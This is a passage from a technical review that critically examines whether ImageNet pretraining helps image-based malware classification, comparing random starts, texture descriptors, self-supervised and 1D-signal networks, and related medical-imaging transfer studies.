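Runs 3, 4 and 6 have the same listed settings, all with a random start, yet their scores range over 2.2 points, more than either gain from pretraining. Unlisted differences in settings account for at least part of the spread. Abouelkhaire (2024), in *Harnessing Image-Based Deep Learning for Advanced Malware Classification*, the master's thesis behind the paper, explains that runs 3 and 4 compared learning rates of 0.01 and 0.001. From run 6 onwards, the optimiser also used a different β1, a setting that controls how it averages the weights during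 training.

The 1.3-point gap between runs 3 and 4 is about as large as the gain from pretraining without augmentation. A study that had tuned only the pretrained network could easily have reported a gain two or three times too big. Abouelkhaire chose the settings on randomly initialised networks and then tested pretrained weights, so if the settings favoured either initialisation, it was probably the random one.

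The pretrained networks vary as much as the randomly initialised ones. Runs 2 and 7 both started from ImageNet weights and have identical listed settings, but they scored 0.6315 and 0.6536. They are not in the table because they used the older optimiser. Five of the six randomly initialised networks scored higher than 0.6315.

Nobody repeated run 6 or run 9 with different random seeds, so the size of chance variation is unknown. If repeated runs of each configuration had a standard deviation of 0.8 points, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of 0.8 × √2, or about 1.1 points, and a gain of 1.2 points could easily arise by chance. With five runs of each, the standard deviation of the difference between their averages would fall to about 0.5 points, and the same gain would be fairly convincing.

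The choice of test images adds to the uncertainty. A rough calculation from the number of images of each type suggests that a different test set could move average recall by about 1.5 points either way. The difference between two networks is less uncertain, since both are tested on the same images and tend to misclassify the same ones, but a gain that came from one or two rare types might not appear on another split.

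The labels may also limit how much any method can gain. Abouelkhaire and colleagues note that some type names are nearly identical. For example, the Tiny subset has separate types called Trj and Troj, which both look like abbreviations of "trojan". If a network confuses them, the reason may be that antivirus companies use different names for the same type.

Both controlled comparisons favour pretraining, which is some evidence that it helps, but there would be a one in four chance of this even if pretraining made no difference. A small benefit is plausible, especially as the rarest type has only about 79 training images. But the results are also compatible with no benefit, or with a benefit of three points.

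The thesis supports its case for pretraining by comparing all the runs, where the pretrained networks averaged 2.2 points higher than the others. But much of that difference comes from augmentation, which five of the nine pretrained runs used and only one of the six others did.

### Augmentation compared with pretraining

Adding Mixup and TrivialAugment to a pretrained network with a feature pyramid raised macro-F1 from 0.6654 (run 8) to 0.6927 (run 15). This 2.7-point gain is larger than either gain from pretraining, though it also comes from single runs. Mixup alone added 0.7 points to the pretrained network on grey images.

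Augmentation seems to help about as much with a random start. Run 12 scored 2.2 points more than run 6. It also had colour images and a feature pyramid, but neither noticeably raised macro-F1 elsewhere in the experiment. The augmented network with a random start beat the pretrained network without augmentation, 0.6755 to 0.6656. Someone choosing between augmentation and pretraining would do better to start with augmentation.

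Abouelkhaire and colleagues attribute the largest gains to pretraining and augmentation together. The thesis concludes more cautiously that no component gave a significant advantage on its own. The experiment also does not show whether pretraining saves training time, which was its clearest benefit on Malimg, because both reported training lengths (96 epochs with the older optimiser and 10 with the newer one) are for randomly initialised models.

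### Larger networks and frozen features on the full collection

Bigger networks do not do much better on MalNet-Image. On the full collection, Freitas and colleagues got a type macro-F1 of 0.460 from a MobileNetV2 (1.9 million weights), 0.467 from ResNet-18 (12 million) and 0.479 from ResNet-50 (26 million). ResNet-101 (45 million) reached about 0.48 in a later version of their results. All these networks started from random weights, so the small differences suggest that their scores are not limited by a lack of capacity.

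Freitas and colleagues also tried ImageNet weights on the full collection, for the simpler task of telling malicious apps from harmless ones. The pretrained ResNet-18 had a macro-F1 of 0.48, compared with 0.86 for one trained from scratch. They suggest that pretraining helps less when there are many training images.

A plentiful supply of images would explain why the randomly initialised network did well, but not why the pretrained one did so badly. The pretrained network probably did little more than call every app malicious, which would also give a macro-F1 of 0.48 because malicious apps make up 93.7% of the collection. Freitas and colleagues had frozen all of it except the last layer, so training could adjust only about a thousand weights, compared with 12 million in the randomly initialised network. A simple classifier on frozen ImageNet features failed at this task under these settings,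 but this does not show that ImageNet weights are a worse starting point than random ones, because the frozen layers could not be trained on the new images.

### Pretraining on unlabelled malware images

If photographs are a poor source of features for byteplots, pretraining on byteplots themselves might work better. This does not require labels, because in self-supervised learning the network trains on a task whose answers come from the images, such as filling in missing parts.

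*Self-Supervised Vision Transformers for Malware Detection* (Seneviratne, Shariffdeen and colleagues, 2022) applies this approach to MalNet-Image with a system called SHERLOCK. SHERLOCK divides each image into 196 patches, hides three-quarters of them and trains a vision transformer to reconstruct them from the remaining 49. The researchers then replaced the part that reconstructs patches with a classifier and fine-tuned the whole network on labelled images.

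| Network | Weighting of rare classes | Macro-F1, 47 types | Macro-F1, 696 families |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, random start | None | 0.467 | 0.454 |
| ResNet-18, random start | Higher | 0.488 | 0.448 |
| ResNet-50, random start | None | 0.479 | 0.468 |
| SHERLOCK | Higher | 0.497 | 0.491 |

SHERLOCK was trained with extra weight on rare classes. Compared with a ResNet-18 also trained with this weighting, it scores 0.9 points higher on types and 4.3 points higher on families. Its lead over ResNet-50 on families is 2.3 points. Seneviratne and colleagues instead compare SHERLOCK with the networks that Freitas and colleagues trained without the extra weight, and its lead over that ResNet-18 on types is 3.0 points. On the two-way task of detecting malware, SHERLOCK scored 0.854, slightly below ResNet-18's 0.862.

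The design does not show whether pretraining on malware caused the gains. SHERLOCK is a transformer with 86 million weights, seven times as many as ResNet-18, and Seneviratne and colleagues did not train the same transformer from random or ImageNet weights. To argue that photographs are a worse source of pretraining data, they cite the 0.48 from Freitas and colleagues and describe that network as fine-tuned, although only its last layer had been trained. Comparing the two sources would require training the same transformer from random, ImageNet and malware-pretrained weights, with identical fine-tuning.

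In *BinImg2Vec*, Lee, Tay and Chua (2022) ran a cleaner test of self-supervised learning, though not of pretraining. They trained a convolutional network on byteplots from 61 Windows malware families, with and without a self-supervised task added to the same training. In that task, one copy of the network received an image with parts hidden and had to produce the same features as another copy that received the whole image. Across three runs of each version, accuracy was between 94.9% and 95.6% without the task and between 98.9% and 99.1% with it. The gain was almost four points and repeated runs differed by less than one, so this is much stronger evidence than the single runs on MalNet-Image Tiny. However, they did not test a network with ImageNet weights either.

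Later systems use both sources of images. In *MalSort*, Wang, Shi and colleagues combine masking of malware images with a Swin Transformer, which relates patches mainly to their neighbours. In *ViPER*, Qaiser, Tahir and colleagues (2026) start instead from DINOv2, a transformer pretrained on unlabelled photographs. They adapt it to 200,000 byteplots of Windows programs by training only 1.5 million of its 88.7 million weights, and it distinguishes malicious from harmless programs with a balanced accuracy of 85.2%. They describe the usefulness of transfer from natural images to byteplots as "an open empirical question".

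The default network in *Neural Fingerprints for Malware Analysis* starts from ImageNet weights, trains on labelled images from MalNet-Image Tiny, and then matches Malimg files without retraining. The closest match belongs to the right family 88.5% of the time, so features learned from Android malware carry over to Windows malware to a considerable extent. That accuracy is below the 97.4% that Nataraj obtained by matching GIST features. Because the network learned from both photographs and malware, the 88.5% doesn't show how much each contributed.

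## ImageNet features, texture descriptors and malware-trained networks compared

Even when pretraining beats a random start, it can still be a poor choice if a method that uses no photographs does better on the same files. In September 2026, Lokhande and colleagues compared three approaches on 17 malware families with 1,000 files each. Hand-designed descriptors were the most accurate, at 77.8%. A network trained on the malware images from a random start reached 74.8%, and frozen features from ImageNet networks reached 73.8%. All three were well above the 6% expected from guessing but far from 100%, so this collection leaves more room for methods to differ than Malimg does.

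Frozen features test filters learned from photographs more directly than fine-tuning does, because fine-tuning changes the filters and a high score may come from what the network learned from malware. With frozen features, the classifier receives only the output of the original filters, so it cannot separate two families for which that output is the same.

### The descriptors and the eight drawings

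Most of the hand-designed features come from the histogram of oriented gradients (HOG), which records the directions of edges in each part of an image. HOG divides the image into cells of 16 by 16 pixels and measures how much the brightness in each cell changes in each of nine directions. It then rescales the results within overlapping blocks of two by two cells. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 13 × 13 = 169 blocks with 4 × 9 = 36 numbers each, or 6,084 in all.

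Haralick features describe an image's texture but not where in the image it occurs. They are computed from a table of how often a pixel of one brightness lies next to a pixel of another. Thirteen numbers, such as contrast and correlation, summarise the table. For example, a chessboard and an image with a black left half and a white right half contain equal amounts of black and white, but the chessboard's table counts more black pixels next to white ones because the colours meet between all neighbouring squares instead of along a single line.

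Another 38 numbers are simple statistics, such as average colour, the number of edges and the amount of noise. Lokhande and colleagues ranked all 6,135 numbers by usefulness and repeatedly dropped the lowest-ranked fifth. For greyscale images they kept 50, of which 26 came from HOG, nine were Haralick features and 15 were simple statistics.

The images come from *A Comparison of Selected Image Transformation Techniques for Malware Classification* (Agrawal, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025), which converts every file to an image in eight ways. Some use a Hilbert curve, a winding path that keeps bytes close together in the image if they are close together in the file. The table gives the best accuracy for each conversion method and type of feature.

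| Drawing | What a pixel shows | Descriptors | Frozen ImageNet features | Malware-trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greyscale | One byte, row by row | 77.6% | 73.8% | 74.8% |
| HIT | Byte type and local randomness, in different colour channels | 77.8% | 72.4% | 74.6% |
| Byteclass | Type of byte, such as zero or control character | 75.2% | 73.5% | 69.9% |
| Byteclass Hilbert | The same types along a Hilbert curve | 75.6% | 70.8% | 72.7% |
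| Entropy Hilbert | Randomness of the nearby bytes, along a Hilbert curve | 75.4% | 70.6% | 74.2% |
| Bigram Cartesian | How often one byte value follows another | 67.6% | 66.4% | 71.4% |
| Bigram Polar | The same counts, placed by angle and radius | 67.9% | 62.8% | 70.9% |
| Spiral | How common each byte value is | 69.1% | 62.2% | 69.4% |

The texture descriptors beat the frozen ImageNet features on all eight drawings. The malware-trained network beat the ImageNet features on seven, with its largest leads on the two bigram drawings and the spiral. In those three, a pixel's position determines which byte value or pair it represents. An object in a photograph keeps its label wherever it appears, so ImageNet training may favour features that ignore position.

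### How firm the ranking is

The descriptors beat the ImageNet features by 4.0 points, or 68 of the 1,700 test files, a gap that the choice of test files could not easily explain. The malware-trained network leads the ImageNet features by only one point, or 17 files. Their 95% confidence intervals overlap (72.7% to 76.9% for the network and 71.7% to 75.9% for the ImageNet features), so the two may be equally good.

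The best ImageNet score is the highest of 144 combinations of network, drawing and classifier, while the best descriptor score is the highest of 16, so the ImageNet score is more likely to be high by luck. However, Lokhande and colleagues removed unhelpful descriptors while giving the classifiers every ImageNet feature, up to 4,096 per image. By their description, the malware-trained network learned from 15,300 files and the classifiers using the other features learned from 11,900, which could explain the network's small lead.

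An appendix gives a second set of results, apparently from another run, with the same ranking: 77.9% for descriptors, 75.2% for the malware-trained network and 73.9% for ImageNet features. The last five ImageNet scores in the table come from that appendix. Where the two sets overlap, ImageNet scores differ by up to 1.6 points, so small gaps in those rows mean little.

Accuracy depended much more on the classifier trained on the features than on the ImageNet network that produced them. ResNet50's best accuracy was 73.8%, and VGG16 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16 both reached 73.5%. Across all networks and drawings, random forests averaged 67.6% and support vector machines, which look for a boundary with the widest margin between classes, averaged 49.7%. The support vector machines probably had unsuitable settings, since they work well on VGG16 features in other research.

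### How much of the signal is texture

Agrawal and colleagues had already tested several methods on the same 17,000 files, split differently into training and test sets. They describe retraining only the last layer of three ImageNet networks. They also trained classifiers on byte counts, which record how often each of the 256 byte values occurs in a file and require no image. The table gives the best result for each method, using greyscale images for those that need images.

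| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| HOG | 75.1% |
| Haralick features | 72.3% |
| VGG16 | 71.9% |
| Byte counts, no image | 69.1% |
| DenseNet121 | 57.6% |
| InceptionV3 | 54.8% |

Thirteen Haralick features, which don't record where a pattern lies, gave 72.3% accuracy. This supports the claim that malware families differ in texture. It also makes the ImageNet result less impressive, because the 2,048 features from ResNet50 were only 1.5 points more accurate in the later experiments. If photographic filters were especially good at describing byteplot texture, their lead over 13 features would probably be larger.

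Much of the texture signal may come from byte frequencies, since byte counts alone reached 69.1%. The comparison isn't exact, because the counts cover the whole file while the greyscale image covers only its first 50,176 bytes. In most families, more than 95% of files are longer than that.

The descriptors also record position. Lokhande and colleagues selected one set of 83 numbers for the Byteclass Hilbert drawing, and 62 of them come from HOG. If the numbering follows the usual order, 26 of those 62 describe three of the 169 blocks, all at the corner where the curve starts. That corner contains the beginning of the file, including its header. The descriptors' success therefore depends partly on information from a particular part of the file rather than on texture.

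Turning data into an image can also lose information. The spiral drawing arranges the same 256 byte frequencies that Agrawal and colleagues used as their baseline, but their classifiers reached at most 59.6% on the drawings, compared with 69.1% on the frequencies themselves. They conclude from the other drawings that converting files to images is valuable in itself. But byte frequencies ignore the order of the bytes, so any method that takes order into account could produce the same gain over them.

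### Combining the three kinds of features

Lokhande and colleagues also averaged the probabilities from many classifiers and chose the family with the highest average. They selected the classifiers using files kept separate from the test set.

| Features | Best single classifier | Fifteen classifiers averaged |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptors | 77.8% | 80.2% |
| Malware-trained network | 74.8% | 78.4% |
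| Frozen ImageNet features | 73.8% | 76.4% |

The best combination uses only texture descriptors and reaches 80.2% accuracy. Averaging the fifteen best classifiers of each kind, 45 in all, gave 78.9%, so adding ImageNet features and the malware-trained network lowered accuracy by 1.3 points.

The three kinds of features may still contain different information. To measure how much they differ, the team compared the answers of the five best classifiers of each kind in pairs. Two classifiers disagreed on 16.5% of files when they used the same kind of features and on 21.5% when they used different kinds. The team interprets the extra five percentage points as a sign that the features complement each other modestly.

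Disagreement between two classifiers is useful only if one of them is right. A weaker classifier disagrees with a stronger one more often because it makes more mistakes, and equal averaging gives those mistakes the same weight as the stronger classifier's predictions. A method that learned when to trust each classifier, which Lokhande and colleagues propose for future work, might still gain something from the ImageNet features.

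### A collection on which ImageNet features won

Rezende, Ruppert and colleagues got the opposite ranking in *Malicious Software Classification using VGG16 Deep Neural Network’s Bottleneck Features* (2018), which used 10,136 files from 20 families. They assigned each file the family of its nearest neighbour in the training set and varied only the features. Accuracy was 90.8% with frozen VGG16 features, 89.4% with GIST, 89.1% with counts of opcodes (the basic instructions in a program's machine code), 83.7% with byte counts and 76.1% with raw pixels.

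Rezende and colleagues divided the collection into ten parts and used each part once as the test set. VGG16 beat GIST in all ten rounds, by 0.3 to 2.0 points, so the small average lead is probably real for this collection. A tuned support vector machine raised the accuracy of the VGG16 features to 93.0%. They present this result as better than earlier approaches, but they didn't try the same classifier on GIST or opcodes.

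Several differences could explain why ImageNet features outperformed descriptors here but did worse than them in 2026. Rezende and colleagues used the output of VGG16's last convolutional block, which still records a pattern's position on a seven-by-seven grid. Lokhande and colleagues averaged ResNet50's features over the whole image. They also used different descriptors and selected the most useful ones for the task, while GIST is the same for every task. The malware differed too, and nobody has run both sets of descriptors on both collections.

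Even on photographs of textures, hand-designed descriptors sometimes outperform frozen ImageNet features. *FLEX-LBP* (2026) cites a 2019 comparison of 68 descriptors in which averaged ResNet-50 features came first. Network features were markedly better on average, especially when textures varied across the image or photographic conditions changed. Hand-designed descriptors were better for uniform textures under steady conditions. Byteplots have no lighting or camera angle, which removes one advantage of ImageNet features, but the texture of a byteplot does vary from one section of the file to the next.

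Rezende and colleagues also trained VGG16 from random initial weights, and its accuracy was 11.3%. The network failed to learn, so it is not a usable control. It scored close to 13.8% in seven of the ten rounds and 2.5%, 8.5% and 5.0% in the other three, as one would expect if it gave every file in a round the same label and that label varied between rounds. This would also explain why it seemed to recognise exactly four families over all ten rounds. The 82-point gap between this network and the best pretrained result shows that one set of training settings failed, but it is weak evidence about the value of pretraining on photographs.

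Also in 2018, Yajamanam, Selvin and colleagues compared GIST with a retrained ImageNet network on Malimg in *Deep Learning versus Gist Descriptors for Image-based Malware Classification*. The network was more than 98% accurate and GIST was 97% accurate, which the researchers judged equally good. They also mixed bytes from harmless programs into the malware, which lowered GIST's accuracy to 92%. They did not repeat this test with the network, so the comparison doesn't show which method is harder to fool.

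### When the filters can change

The 2026 ranking applies to features from near the end of a frozen network, so it does not show that the same ImageNet weights would still lose after fine-tuning. Fine-tuning recovered the accuracy that Yosinski and colleagues lost by freezing layers, and Mitsuhashi and Shinagawa got their best results with relatively few weights frozen. Lokhande and colleagues name fine-tuning as a next step.

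In the ViPER experiments, adapting DINOv2 to byteplots improved its accuracy. Qaiser and colleagues first trained only a small classifier on DINOv2's frozen features, using 140,000 byteplots of harmless and malicious Windows programs. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes, was 81.3%. It rose to 85.0% when they used LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains small corrections to them, and to 85.2% when they also added a second task, recognising packed files.

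The 3.6-point gain from LoRA is unlikely to be due to chance, because the test set has 30,000 files and repeating the full system with different random seeds changed the result by only 0.6 points. Filters learned from photographs evidently missed information that a modest adjustment could recover. If ResNet50 gained as much on the 17 families, it would almost match the descriptors' 77.8%, but a gain on one task may not carry over to another.

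Qaiser and colleagues tested only one frozen model, DINOv2, so their results do not rank modern image models by the quality of their frozen features. They also fine-tuned the last block of a ResNet-50, which reached 82.5%. This was higher than frozen DINOv2 and lower than the adapted version, but ResNet-50 and DINOv2 differ in design, size and pretraining data. They did not test a randomly initialized network or a texture descriptor.

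### Header features and unfamiliar families

Some methods classify files without converting them to images. *Transfer Learning for Image-Based Malware Classification* compared a pretrained ResNet34 with nearest-neighbour matching on 54 facts about each file, such as code size and number of sections. The malware came from Malicia, a collection dominated by a few families, and the harmless files were Windows programs.

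| Task | Pretrained ResNet34 on images | Nearest neighbour on file facts |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless or malicious | 97.61% | 99.60% |
| Four families and harmless programs | 92.93% | 99.43% |
| Harmless or malicious, unfamiliar families | 91.17% | 89.00% |

Nearest-neighbour matching was far more accurate than the network when the training and test files came from the same families. In the last row, the researchers simulated zero-day malware, which defenders have not seen before. They trained on four large families and tested on malware from the small ones, together with 704 harmless programs from a different source. Both methods were less accurate in this test, but the network was 2.2 points ahead.

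The change of order makes sense if nearest-neighbour matching depended on close relatives in the training set. One family supplied 5,820 files, so most of its test files probably had near-copies among the training files. The researchers conclude that the image-based network generalises somewhat better. However, the zero-day test had 1,156 files by their counts, so the lead is only about 25 files. It also comes from a single set of unfamiliar families. The network also missed 21% of the malware.

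The experiment compares two complete systems, so it can't isolate the effect of ImageNet pretraining. A randomly initialized ResNet34 might have done just as well on unfamiliar families, and a stronger classifier on the 54 facts might have matched the pretrained network.

### Reading the file as a one-dimensional signal

If two-dimensional texture were important, a network that never arranged bytes in rows should do worse. In *Signal-Based Malware Classification Using 1D CNNs*, Wilkie, Hindy and colleagues (2025) resized each file to a line of 65,536 values, the number of pixels in a 256 by 256 image. They converted standard image networks to read this line. Each three-by-three filter became a filter over nine consecutive values, and filters that had moved two pixels at a time in each direction now moved four values at a time along the line. The number of weights and the amount of computation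 stayed the same.

They did not use ImageNet weights, which would not fit this design well. A 3×3 filter learned from photographs, once flattened into nine values, would treat pixels from three rows as neighbours in a line. The table gives F1 scores for the 47 types in MalNet-Image and the nine families in the Microsoft collection.

| Network | MalNet types, image | MalNet types, signal | Microsoft, image | Microsoft, signal |
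|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.467 | 0.482 | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.479 | 0.486 | 0.972 | 0.991 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.471 | 0.499 | 0.978 | 0.980 |
| DenseNet169 | 0.477 | 0.488 | 0.981 | 0.985 |
| MobileNetV2, half width | 0.460 | 0.482 | 0.956 | 0.984 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.453 | 0.481 | 0.958 | 0.989 |

The signal version scored higher in all twelve comparisons. On MalNet types it gained 0.7 to 2.8 points, similar to the gains of 1.2 and 1.7 points from ImageNet weights on the Tiny subset. Each score seems to come from a single run, and the image scores for MalNet match those that Freitas and colleagues published, so the two versions may have run on different software. Even so, twelve results in the same direction are good evidence that a network does no worse when its input is not arranged in rows.

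Wilkie and colleagues attribute the gain to avoiding false connections between rows and to keeping exact values that an image would round to whole numbers. By their own measurements, rounding hardly matters, since it added an error of only about 1 on MalNet, where shrinking a file as an image and enlarging it again gave a mean squared error of 3,758. Resizing the file as a single line of bytes in the same way gave an error of 3,238, so part of the gain may come from better resizing.

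They also built a larger signal network and compared it with SHERLOCK, the transformer that Seneviratne and colleagues pretrained on malware images. The signal network scored 0.874 against SHERLOCK's 0.854 for detecting malware, 0.503 against 0.497 for types and 0.507 against 0.491 for families. It had no pretraining but used an improved training procedure. That procedure alone raised the small signal version of ResNet-18 from 0.482 to 0.518 on types, higher than either of the large networks.

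## Medical scans and the causes of transfer gains

The malware experiments measure how much pretraining changes accuracy and training time, but they don't show why. Medical imaging researchers have studied the causes directly. One possible cause is feature reuse, in which filters learned from photographs also detect something useful in scans. Another is weight scaling, in which the magnitudes of the pretrained weights suit training, whatever patterns the weights detect. Only feature reuse would support the argument from texture.

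### Two large medical tasks

In *Transfusion*, Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019) trained the same networks from ImageNet weights and from random weights. The tasks were to detect diabetic eye disease serious enough for a referral, using about 250,000 training photographs of the retina, and to detect five conditions in CheXpert, a collection of about 223,000 chest X-rays. They used two standard networks and four small ones of their own design, called CBR, with four or five convolutional layers.

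Each score is an AUC, the chance that a network ranks a random image with the disease above a random image without it, so guessing gives 50%. All scores are averages over three runs, and those in the X-ray columns are also averages over the five conditions.

| Network | Weights | Retina, random start | Retina, ImageNet start | X-rays, random start | X-rays, ImageNet start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
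| ResNet50 | 23.6 million | 96.4% | 96.7% | 83.5% | 83.2% |
| Inception-v3 | 22.9 million | 96.6% | 96.7% | not reported | not reported |
| CBR-LargeT | 8.5 million | 96.2% | 96.2% | 84.2% | 84.3% |
| CBR-LargeW | 8.4 million | 95.8% | 95.8% | 82.5% | 84.3% |
| CBR-Small | 2.1 million | 95.7% | 95.8% | 83.0% | 83.8% |
| CBR-Tiny | 1.1 million | 95.8% | 95.8% | 82.3% | 83.5% |

On retinal images, pretraining added at most 0.3 points. The smallest network scored within a point of the best one, although it is far less accurate on ImageNet.

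The X-ray results are less clear-cut than the paper's conclusion that transfer doesn't help significantly. Transfer improved detection of fluid in the lungs for all four small networks, by 1.1 to 4.9 points, but worsened detection of consolidation for three of them, by 1.0 to 2.0 points. Repeated runs typically differed by about a point, so the largest gains are probably real.

Raghu and colleagues describe both tasks as depending on small variations in local texture, such as the red dots that indicate diabetic eye disease. Burgert and colleagues, however, found that their retina networks lost little accuracy without texture. If Raghu and colleagues are right, a network with a few hundred thousand training images can learn the texture filters it needs without ImageNet pretraining.

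### Keeping the scale and discarding the filters

Pretraining did make the networks train faster. To find out whether this required the learned filters, Raghu and colleagues built a starting point with the scale of the pretrained weights but none of their patterns:

1. For each layer of the pretrained network, calculate the mean and variance of its weights.
2. Replace every weight in that layer with a random number from a normal distribution with the same mean and variance.
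3. Set the batch normalisation values to neutral ones.
4. Train the whole network on the medical images.

If every filter in a layer were the vertical-edge filter with columns of −1, 0 and 1, the layer's weights would have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of about 0.82. Nine random numbers drawn with that mean and standard deviation would be about as large as the original weights, but they would not detect vertical edges.

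The scale of the weights matters because a signal passes through many layers. If each of 50 layers multiplied the signal by 1.2, it would grow about 9,000-fold, and if each multiplied it by 0.8, it would almost vanish. Batch normalisation largely prevents this, but the size of the weights still affects how much each training step changes them relative to that size.

The scale-only start made ResNet50 train faster than an ordinary random start on retinal images and on four of the five X-ray conditions. The small networks benefited less. Randomly rearranging the pretrained weights within each layer gave about the same speed, so matching the weights' exact distribution helped little more than matching their mean and variance. Part of the speed gain from pretraining therefore does not come from feature reuse.

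Raghu and colleagues also reduced the number of retina photographs and measured ResNet50's AUC.

| Training images | Random start | Scale only | ImageNet start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 92.2% | not reported | 94.6% |
| 10,000 | 93.3% | 94.4% | 94.8% |
| 50,000 | 95.3% | 95.5% | 95.7% |
| 100,000 | 95.9% | 95.8% | 96.0% |

With 10,000 images, the right scale alone recovered 1.1 of the 1.5 points that pretraining added. That share is approximate because the paper doesn't report how much these results varied across repeated runs.

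Network size partly explains the gain from pretraining when data is scarce. With 5,000 images, pretraining raised ResNet50's score by 2.4 points, but it raised the scores of the two larger CBR networks, both smaller than ResNet50, by only 0.3 and 0.1. Both CBR networks reached 93.6% without pretraining, so using either one instead of ResNet50 gave more than half the improvement that pretraining gave ResNet50.

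### Which layers carry the benefit

Raghu and colleagues then copied the pretrained weights into only the first part of ResNet50, gave the rest random weights and trained everything. They counted the training steps needed to reach an AUC of 91% on retinal images. Copying the first layer alone gave the largest single gain in training speed. That layer has 64 filters of 7 by 7 pixels in three colours, or 9,408 weights, which is 0.04% of the network. With 5,000 images, copying that layer also raised the final AUC from 92.2% to 92.9%.

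Even this gain didn't require photographs, because Gabor filters generated from a formula worked as well in the first layer as the pretrained filters. The task didn't require Gabor filters either, since CBR-Small did not learn them from a random start and lost some of its ImageNet-pretrained ones during fine-tuning.

Comparing the features before and after training also suggested that the network reuses pretrained features in its lowest layers. Pretrained features stayed clearly more similar to their starting point than random ones did, but only in the first two stages of the network. The comparison needs the random start as a control because ResNet50's first layer changed little during training even when it started from random weights. Finding a pretrained filter mostly unchanged after training is therefore weak evidence that the network uses it.

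Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, disrupted patterns in the images rather than in the weights. They cut photographs, clip art and quick sketches into squares, some as small as a single pixel, and shuffled them. As the squares shrank, pretraining's relative advantage in final accuracy also shrank for photographs and clip art, as expected if the advantage came from feature reuse. For sketches, the advantage did not shrink steadily.

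Training speed, however, stayed fairly steady for the pretrained networks as the squares shrank, but dropped drastically for the randomly initialised ones. Filters can't find visual patterns in shuffled pixels, so some of the speed advantage must have another source. Neyshabur and colleagues attribute that part to low-level statistics, such as the distribution of pixel values.

They also found that two fine-tuned networks share more mistakes than a fine-tuned network and one trained from random initialisation do. This may explain why Chen gained a little accuracy on malware by combining the two kinds.

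### Smaller collections and transformers

Matsoukas, Haslum and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes Transfer Learning Work For Medical Images*, argue that Raghu and colleagues studied an unusual case, in which convolutional networks are trained on large collections that look unlike ImageNet. Matsoukas's team tested two convolutional networks and two transformers on five medical collections. They trained each model from a random start, a scale-only start and ImageNet weights, and repeated every experiment five times.

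Having all three starts makes it possible to divide the gain from pretraining into two parts:

gain from scale = scale-only score − random-start score

gain from filters = ImageNet score − scale-only score

For ResNet50 on mammograms, the three AUCs are 91.9%, 93.3% and 95.7%, so scale accounts for 1.4 points of the gain and the filters for 2.4. The table gives both parts for ResNet50 and for DeiT-S, a transformer of similar size. Scores are out of 100. The distance column shows how much each collection differs from ImageNet, measured with the features of an image network, and higher numbers mean less similar images.

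| Collection | Images | Distance | ResNet50, scale | ResNet50, filters | DeiT-S, scale | DeiT-S, filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retinas | 3,662 | 160 | +0.3 | +4.0 | +3.7 | +17.3 |
| Mammograms | 10,239 | 155 | +1.4 | +2.4 | −1.2 | +5.4 |
| Skin lesions | 25,331 | 141 | −2.9 | +16.0 | +3.1 | +21.7 |
| Chest X-rays | 224,316 | 181 | −0.2 | +0.6 | −0.6 | +5.8 |
| Lymph-node tissue | 327,680 | 202 | +1.1 | +0.1 | −0.5 | +4.6 |

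On the three smaller collections, pretraining helped both networks, and most of the gain came from the filters. On the two large ones, ResNet50 gained little. Matsoukas and colleagues attribute these small gains mostly to the scale of the pretrained weights. That fits the tissue images but not the X-rays, where copying only the scale did slightly worse than random initialization.

DeiT-S gained from the filters on every collection. On retinal images it scored 68.4 from random weights, far below ResNet50's 84.5, but with ImageNet weights the two were about level (89.4 and 88.8). Unlike a convolutional network, which compares neighbouring pixels by design, a transformer has to learn from data that nearby patches matter. With the scale-only start, DeiT-S related patches across the whole image and did not learn a mixture of local and distant connections.

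These results support Taylor and BusiReddyGari's decision to use a pretrained transformer on a small malware collection. They give less support to the decision to train the convolutional network from random weights, since pretraining also helped ResNet50 on small collections.

Matsoukas and colleagues conclude that gains are larger for collections that are smaller or more like ImageNet. These two causes are hard to separate using their five collections, because the two largest are also the least similar to ImageNet. The gains are also hard to compare between rows, since the retina and skin tasks use different scores from the other three.

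The team also copied ImageNet weights into the first few blocks of each network and used scale-only weights for the rest. On large collections, copying any block barely helped the convolutional networks, but on small ones each additional block helped a little. DeiT-S gained most from its early blocks, and a version with only its first five blocks did about as well as the full twelve-block network. Raghu and colleagues' finding that reuse is limited to the lowest layers may therefore apply mainly to convolutional networks with plenty of training data, which can relearn the later layers.

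The two papers' results still differ for convolutional networks with little data. Scale accounted for most of ResNet50's gain on 10,000 retina photographs in the 2019 experiments, but almost none of its gain on 3,662 in 2022. Tuning may explain part of the difference. Matsoukas and colleagues searched for a learning rate for each start and chose one three times higher for the random start, whereas Raghu and colleagues used standard settings throughout. Better scaling can help a poorly tuned random start more than a well-tuned one. The tasks and metrics also differ, so the share of the gain due to scale on a malware collection could lie anywhere between these results.

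Vhito and colleagues found no average gain when they applied ImageNet pretraining to Malimg, even though it is about as large as the mammogram collection. This may be because so many of Malimg's files are near-copies.

### Larger collections of photographs

Mustafa, Loh and colleagues (2021), in *Supervised Transfer Learning at Scale for Medical Imaging*, tested whether more photographs and larger networks make transfer more useful. They pretrained networks on 1.3 million, 14 million or 300 million photographs, then fine-tuned them on three medical tasks. The large network in the table is a 101-layer ResNet with three times the usual width and 380 million weights.

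| Network | Pretraining photographs | Skin conditions, accuracy | Chest X-rays, AUC | Mammograms, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ResNet50 | 1.3 million | 58.7% | 76.2% | 85.9% |
| Large ResNet | 1.3 million | 62.0% | 76.9% | 86.8% |
| Large ResNet | 14 million | 64.0% | 77.2% | 87.1% |
| Large ResNet | 300 million | 64.0% | 77.4% | 87.1% |

More than half of the improvement on each task came from changing the network, and the rest came from more photographs. Going from 14 million to 300 million photographs added at most 0.2 points. The skin pictures, which are ordinary photographs, benefited most.

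The large network, pretrained on 300 million photographs, also did better on images from other places. It beat the standard network by 1.5 points on American mammograms after training on British ones, and by 1.9 points on X-rays from another hospital. It matched the standard network's original scores with 62% of the mammograms, 41% of the X-rays and 30% of the skin cases. Needing fewer labelled images would also help with malware, where new families start with few samples.

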